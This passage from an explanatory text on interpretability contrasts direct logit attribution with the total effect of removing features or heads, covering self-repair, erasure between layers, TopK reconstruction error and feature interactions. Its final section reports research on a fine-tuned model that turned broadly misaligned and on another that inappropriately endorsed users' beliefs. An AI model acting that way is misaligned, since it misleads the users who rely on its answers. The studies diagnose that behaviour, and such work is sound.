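The values in the last row are extreme because a two-dimensional state has only one dimension left after the deletion. But a paper could report any of the four numbers as the effect of removing the feature, and only the first row matches the contributions.

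With an output dictionary, subtracting a term from the state isn't possible, because the features have no coefficients in the state. One can remove a feature from the rows, which lowers the score by exactly c_i, or delete its direction u_i from the state. To find the effect of the deletion, let q be the difference between the original rows, since h̃ already includes the gain and the division by σ. The dictionary writes it as

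q = Σ_j β_j u_j + e_q

where β_j = z_{A,j} − z_{B,j} is feature j's coefficient in q and e_q = e_A − e_B is the reconstruction error. The average row has cancelled. If u_i has length 1, deleting it changes h̃ to h̃ − (u_i · h̃) u_i, and the score falls by (u_i · h̃)(u_i · q). Substituting the sum for q gives

drop = c_i + (u_i · h̃) (Σ_{j≠i} β_j u_i · u_j + u_i · e_q)

The terms in the sum are the overlaps with other features, and the last term is the overlap with the error. The drop equals the contribution if u_i is perpendicular to the other features in q and to the error, or if these overlaps cancel.

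Because of the overlaps, the score can even rise when we delete the direction of a feature that contributes positively. Earlier, we replaced the direction (1, 0) with the pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) contributes +1.16 to the score. Deleting its direction also removes 0.33 through its overlap with the other half of the pair, −1.86 through its overlap with feature 2, and −0.12 through the error. The total removed is −0.50, so the score rises by 0.50.

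### How well contributions predict deletions

He and colleagues measured this effect on six models. For each of about 260 logit differences per model, they deleted the directions of the ten features with the largest contributions, one at a time, and then of ten random others. They fitted a line through the origin to the drops as a function of the contributions, using only differences with a relative residual below 50%. A slope of 1 would mean that the two are on the same scale:

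| Model | r² | Slope | r² for random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.89 | 1.66 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.83 | 1.34 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.83 | 1.69 | 0.06 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.03 |

Large contributions predict well how much the score drops when a feature's direction is deleted, and including the comparisons with large residuals hardly changes r². But on the Qwen3.5 models, they underestimate the drops. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, deleting the direction of a feature that contributes 1 logit typically lowers the score by about 1.7.

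For the two smaller Qwen3.5 models, He and colleagues split the slope into the parts in the formula. The contribution itself adds 1, overlap with other features adds 0.68 on Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.35 on Qwen3.5-2B, and the reconstruction error subtracts 0.02 and 0.01. These three parts make up the whole slope. The overlap may add to the slope because features supporting the same token, such as the three deletion features in the earlier email example, often point in similar directions, so deleting one removes part of the others. He and colleagues did not split the slope for Qwen3.5-9B, where it is largest.

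The random features are a weak control, since many of them may have a coefficient of zero in q, and He and colleagues did not match them by size of contribution. More importantly, a short formula gives the drop from the weights and the recorded state, so the test measures the geometry of the dictionary and can't show whether the model uses these features. The edit also comes after the normalization, so σ stays the same and the slopes reflect only overlap.

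Overlap can be useful for editing, because changing a direction that several tokens share affects all of them. He et al. chose features from the rows of five swear words and subtracted a scaled sum of those features' directions from the state that enters the unembedding. When they tested the edit on other swear words, it reversed the ranking in all 23 cases where Qwen3.5-2B had ranked the swear word above an alternative. Directly lowering the logits of the original five words reversed none of the 23.

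He and colleagues compared the feature edit with a much simpler one, which subtracts the average of the five words' rows. They tested both at four strengths, matched by how much the edits changed the model's predictions overall. On Qwen3.5-2B, the feature edit reduced the probability of swear words more at every strength, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The simpler edit reduced it more at every strength on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and at two of the four on R1-Qwen-7B.

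## Direct contribution and total effect

Only the normalization and the unembedding come after the final state. Most features that researchers study are in earlier layers, and removing one changes the input to every later layer. Those layers then compute different outputs, so the logit can change by far more or far less than the feature's own term in the sum.

### Two routes to the score

Let x be the residual stream after some layer and F(x) the sum of everything the later layers add, so that h = x + F(x). Removing feature i subtracts z_i d_i from x. With σ held at its recorded value, the score drops by

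drop = q · (z_i d_i)/σ + q · [F(x) − F(x − z_i d_i)]/σ

The first term is the contribution c_i, or direct effect. The second is the indirect effect, which comes from the change in what the later layers write. Together they make up the total effect. (In a real removal σ changes too, as in the previous section.)

In the running example, the stream was (4, 3) before later layers added (3, −2). Suppose one feature supplies (2, 1) of the earlier stream, and the later layers write their (3, −2) only when this feature is present. With q = (1, −2), the feature's direct effect is zero. But removing it leaves a final state of (2, 2) instead of (7, 1), and with σ fixed at 5 the score drops from 1 to −0.4. The whole 1.4 appears in the sum as the later layers' contribution.

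In another network with the same final state, an early feature writes (4, 0), a later layer detects it and writes (−4, 0), and everything else adds up to (7, 1). The feature contributes 0.8 to the score and the later layer contributes −0.8. Without the feature, the later layer writes nothing, so the final state is still (7, 1) and the score doesn't change.

| Early feature | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
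|---|---|---|---|
| A later layer builds on it | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| A later layer erases it | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Total effects don't add up the way contributions do. In the second network, deleting the later layer's output would raise the score by 0.8 with σ fixed, because the feature's (4, 0) would stay in the stream. The later layer therefore has a total effect of −0.8, while the feature it erases has a total effect of 0.

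Direct effects are very often zero. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, point out that a token's embedding contributes directly only to the logits at its own position and can influence later positions only through the layers in between. The same is true of features. In "The capital city of France is", no feature at "France" has a direct effect on the logit of "Paris" at "is", although a head that reads from the "France" position supplies much of the support for "Paris".

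### Self-repair

Some of the first evidence that direct and total effects differ in real models came from removing attention heads. In their 2022 study of the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues found backup behaviour, in which later heads partly made up for the loss of certain heads that had been removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that, on factual questions, removing one whole attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have trained it to work with parts missing.

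Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, with a million tokens for most of the smaller ones. For each head they computed the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, ran the rest of the model again and measured the new logit. Their definition of self-repair is

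self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses that effect and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Removing a head that had supported a logit sometimes raised that logit. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but they did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit. So no single percentage reduction, such as 70%, would convert a head's contribution into its total effect.

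Removing a head usually shortens the final state, so the rescaling described in the previous section produces part of the repair without any later head or MLP. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of a head in Pythia-160M with output from other text, the denominator shrank on 91% of the selected tokens, and when they used zeros instead, it shrank on all of them. Even a small change in the denominator matters when the logit is large. If the denominator shrinks by a factor of 1.02, removing a head that contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 lowers the logit by only 0.21.

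Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They divided the repair by the direct effect on each token and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. The lower limit turns cases where the normalization made the loss worse into zeros, which raises the average. They treat the figure as a rough indication. It also applies to single logits, and the effect should generally be smaller for logit differences, as the previous section explained.

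Another part comes from MLP neurons that had been cancelling some of the head's contribution. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In over 40% of cases for one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. This figure exaggerates the role of single neurons because it uses only the largest change, while many smaller changes in both directions partly cancel. The neurons also differed between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

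Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was a function the models had learned. They later thought that much of the effect could be a by-product of the experiment, since removing a head can produce internal states that no text would produce. They also offer a more speculative explanation, in which each layer improves the current prediction of the next token. If one head doesn't make a particular improvement, the stream still indicates that it is needed, and a later head with similar abilities can make it.

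### Erasure between layers

In self-repair, the contributions describe the original run correctly, but removing a head has a surprising effect. Erasure makes the list of contributions itself misleading. Janiak, Rager and colleagues studied erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2024, first posted in 2023).

All layers share the residual stream's limited number of dimensions, so it would make sense for a network to clear away information once later layers have used it. Janiak and colleagues identified heads that consistently remove what an earlier head wrote. They isolated the part of the later heads' output that depends on the earlier head's output, and computed direct logit attribution for both. The attributions were negatively correlated. When the earlier head made a large positive contribution to a token's logit, that part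 of the later heads' output tended to make a negative one.

This is the behavior of the second toy network in a real model. The earlier head's vector may function as input to another layer. Like nearly any vector, it still has a nonzero dot product with the unembedding rows, so direct logit attribution shows the head promoting some tokens and suppressing others, and the erasing heads doing the reverse. Both contributions are correct terms of the sum, but they nearly cancel in the final prediction. A reader who sees only the largest terms could conclude that the heads are pushing the model toward different answers.

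The natural remedy for a feature list is to report the summed contribution of the writer and its erasers. But contributions of opposite sign can also come from two unrelated parts, and only an experiment can distinguish the cases. Janiak and colleagues recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another run and so measures the total effect. They also suggest testing prompts with different correct answers, because spurious contributions can cancel when averaged over many prompts. Their study covers one writing head in one small model and does not establish how common such erasure is in large models.

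### The reconstruction error changes too

So far the later parts have been heads and layers. If they are features in a dictionary, an intervention also changes the dictionary's reconstruction error. With σ fixed, subtracting the identity after an intervention from the identity before it gives

Δs = Σ Δc_i + Δr

If Δr were zero, the changes in the features alone would explain the change in the score. At the layer where the researcher intervenes, subtracting z_i d_i from the actual state leaves the error unchanged, so Δr is zero there. At later layers, the error depends on what the model computes, so Δr may not be zero.

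Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this matters. Li used two public TopK autoencoders on neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and prompts that require a singular or plural verb. Each autoencoder selects 16 of its 32,768 features. Li scaled one active feature at the earlier layer to 0, 0.5 or 0.9 times its value and recorded the change in the logit difference between the two verb forms. Li then returned to the original run and replaced only the later layer's features with their values from the scaled run, keeping the original reconstruction error.

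Of 9,600 interventions, 4,893 changed the logit difference by at least 0.034. On these, the size of the mistake in the predicted change was:

| Features at the second layer | Mean error (logits) | Median error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order prediction, same features selected | 0.146 | 0.071 |
| No change at all | 0.237 | 0.116 |
| Exact new values, old reconstruction error | 0.269 | 0.140 |
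| First-order prediction, features selected again | 0.285 | 0.149 |

Li got a worse prediction by using every feature's exact new value than by assuming that nothing had changed. When Li also used the new reconstruction error, the prediction matched the model's result to within rounding, as it must.

A small change in the state can change which features a TopK autoencoder selects, and this can change the error a lot. For example, an autoencoder that keeps one of two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructs the state (3, 2.9) as (3, 0), with an error of (0, 2.9). If the state changes slightly to (2.9, 3), the autoencoder selects the other feature, so the reconstruction becomes (0, 3) and the error becomes (2.9, 0). With q = (1, −2), and before dividing by σ, which is the same for both states, the score changes by −0.3. The features contribute −9 to this change and the error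 contributes +8.7, so holding the error fixed would predict a change 30 times too large.

On five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, setting one feature to zero caused such a switch at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. At the median, the features that entered or left the selection changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times the length of the change in the model's own state, and the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. This also explains the last row of the table. Selecting the features again predicts their new values much better than keeping the old selection. When Li removed a feature completely, reselecting cut the median relative error in the predicted coefficient changes from 0.74 to 0.12. But reselecting also brings in the jumps without the change in reconstruction error that offsets them.

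The problem may be much milder for ReLU autoencoders, whose features fade in and out gradually. In the ReLU pair that Li examined, features that switched on or off accounted for 5% of the squared change in the coefficients, compared with 73–84% for TopK. Li tested the effect on logits only for one TopK pair and only on verb agreement, so the size of the mistakes is unknown for ReLU dictionaries and larger models. The result still matters for attribution graphs, because their recorded errors can be wrong as soon as someone changes a feature.

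### When features interact

You can't always predict the effect of removing several features from their individual total effects. Suppose a later neuron adds 1 to the score only if two features are both present. Removing either one lowers the score by 1, and so does removing both, although the separate effects add up to 2. In a simple form of backup, either feature is enough to activate the neuron, so removing one has no effect but removing both lowers the score by 1.

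Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. On each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and position, removed random subsets of them and recorded the language model's response. They then fitted an additive model, with one number per feature, to the responses from 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. They also fitted a second model that added a number for each pair of features. They did this for six tasks on each of three language models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B.

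The additive model's ranking of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the actual ranking. Adding pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and task. When Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 features into other directions with the same sum, additive models fitted worse in every case. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, they left a median of 2% of the variation unexplained with the autoencoder's features and 12% with the rotated ones.

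Adding features produced much stronger interactions than removing them. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B on a question-answering benchmark. Steering directions are vectors that researchers add to the model's state to change its behaviour. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained and had a rank correlation of 0.59. Including pairwise interactions reduced the unexplained variation to 39% and raised the rank correlation to 0.78.

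The paper proves that features can't interact if everything after the intervention is linear, apart from a constant. This condition holds at the final state with σ fixed, where the contributions in the identity add up exactly. Earlier in the network, features can interact because the later layers are nonlinear. In eight of nine comparisons, the unexplained variation was smaller late in the network than early.

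Ma and colleagues estimated each feature's number from the model's responses to removals, so it includes the indirect effect. The good fit of their additive models therefore doesn't show that direct contributions capture a feature's total effect. In the first toy network, an additive model of this kind would give the feature 1.4, while its direct contribution is zero.

### Attribution as a first screen

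The additive account still has a strong defence. Its terms add up exactly to the score on the actual run, while the effect of removing a feature depends on what the researcher replaces it with. Rushing and Nanda observe that if later heads fully compensate for a removed head, it isn't even clear whether that head was irrelevant or important with a good backup. They add that a search for the important parts of a network can tolerate considerable errors, because a few parts matter far more than the rest and would usually still rank highest.

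Computing a direct contribution also takes only a single dot product, whereas measuring total effects exactly takes a new run of the model for every feature. With 300 active features on each of 1,000 tokens, that would be 300,000 runs. The difference matters less when only a small calculation has to be repeated. On one GPU, Li recomputed a single layer of Pythia-70M for 48 interventions in 2.9 milliseconds, while a prediction based on derivatives took 10.3 milliseconds.

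Screening by direct contribution, however, misses every feature that acts only through later layers. A gradient that runs back through those layers includes such features, and one backward pass gives an estimate for each one, but the estimate is exact only for very small changes. Jantsch and colleagues propose another method that uses one backward pass, which carries the unembedding row back through simplified versions of the layers. Because of how they treat attention, the method's terms no longer add up exactly to the logit.

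In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared gradients with a common alternative, looking for features whose activity correlates with the behaviour of interest. They tested four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When removing a feature changed the answer's log probability, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, while a regression on the feature's activity predicted it in only 17–35%.

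The second range looks worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The regression used only the feature's activity at the last position, and in three of the four models about a third of the selected features affected the answer but were almost never active there. The gap also has a more basic cause. If two features always occur together and the model uses only one, both correlate equally well with the answer, but removing the unused one doesn't change the answer.

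The gradient is limited too, because it becomes less accurate as the change grows. It predicted the effects of small changes almost perfectly. When Guo and colleagues added a feature in an amount equal to its highest observed activity, the gradient usually gave the right sign. At five times that amount, the error was more than half the size of the prediction for most features.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used gradients in this way at OpenAI, to choose features for further experiments. They started with a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. From prompts that sometimes led to bad answers and sometimes to good ones, they sampled 35 pairs of answers, one of each kind. For every feature at a middle layer, in a dictionary that typically has two million,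 they computed

δ_i = −(g · d_i) ((a − ā) · d_i)

at each token of the prompt. Here a is the model's state, ā its average over many prompts, and g the gradient of the loss on the answer, which is low when the answer is probable. A large δ_i means that the feature is more present than usual and makes the answer more likely. They averaged δ_i over the prompt, subtracted the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

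They then suppressed each of the 100 features in the misaligned model, or added it to a separate model without the problem, sampled new answers and had GPT-5 grade them. Many of the features changed the amount of misaligned behaviour. Compared with 100 features chosen because their activity differed most between the two models, more of them had an effect, and the average effect was larger. A second case study, with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, gave the same result.

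The same feature came first in both rankings. Its associated tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It also had the strongest effect of any feature in the two lists of 100, increasing misalignment by 53% in the first study and inappropriate endorsement by 40% in the second.

These experiments show that adding the feature can cause the behaviour. They don't show how much the feature contributed to the original bad answers, since steering can push it beyond its normal level. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report steering only with features from the two lists and with randomly chosen features for comparison, so we don't know how many influential features the ranking missed. It likely missed some that have a backup, because a small change to such a feature may not affect the answer, even if removing both the feature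 and its backup would change the answer completely.
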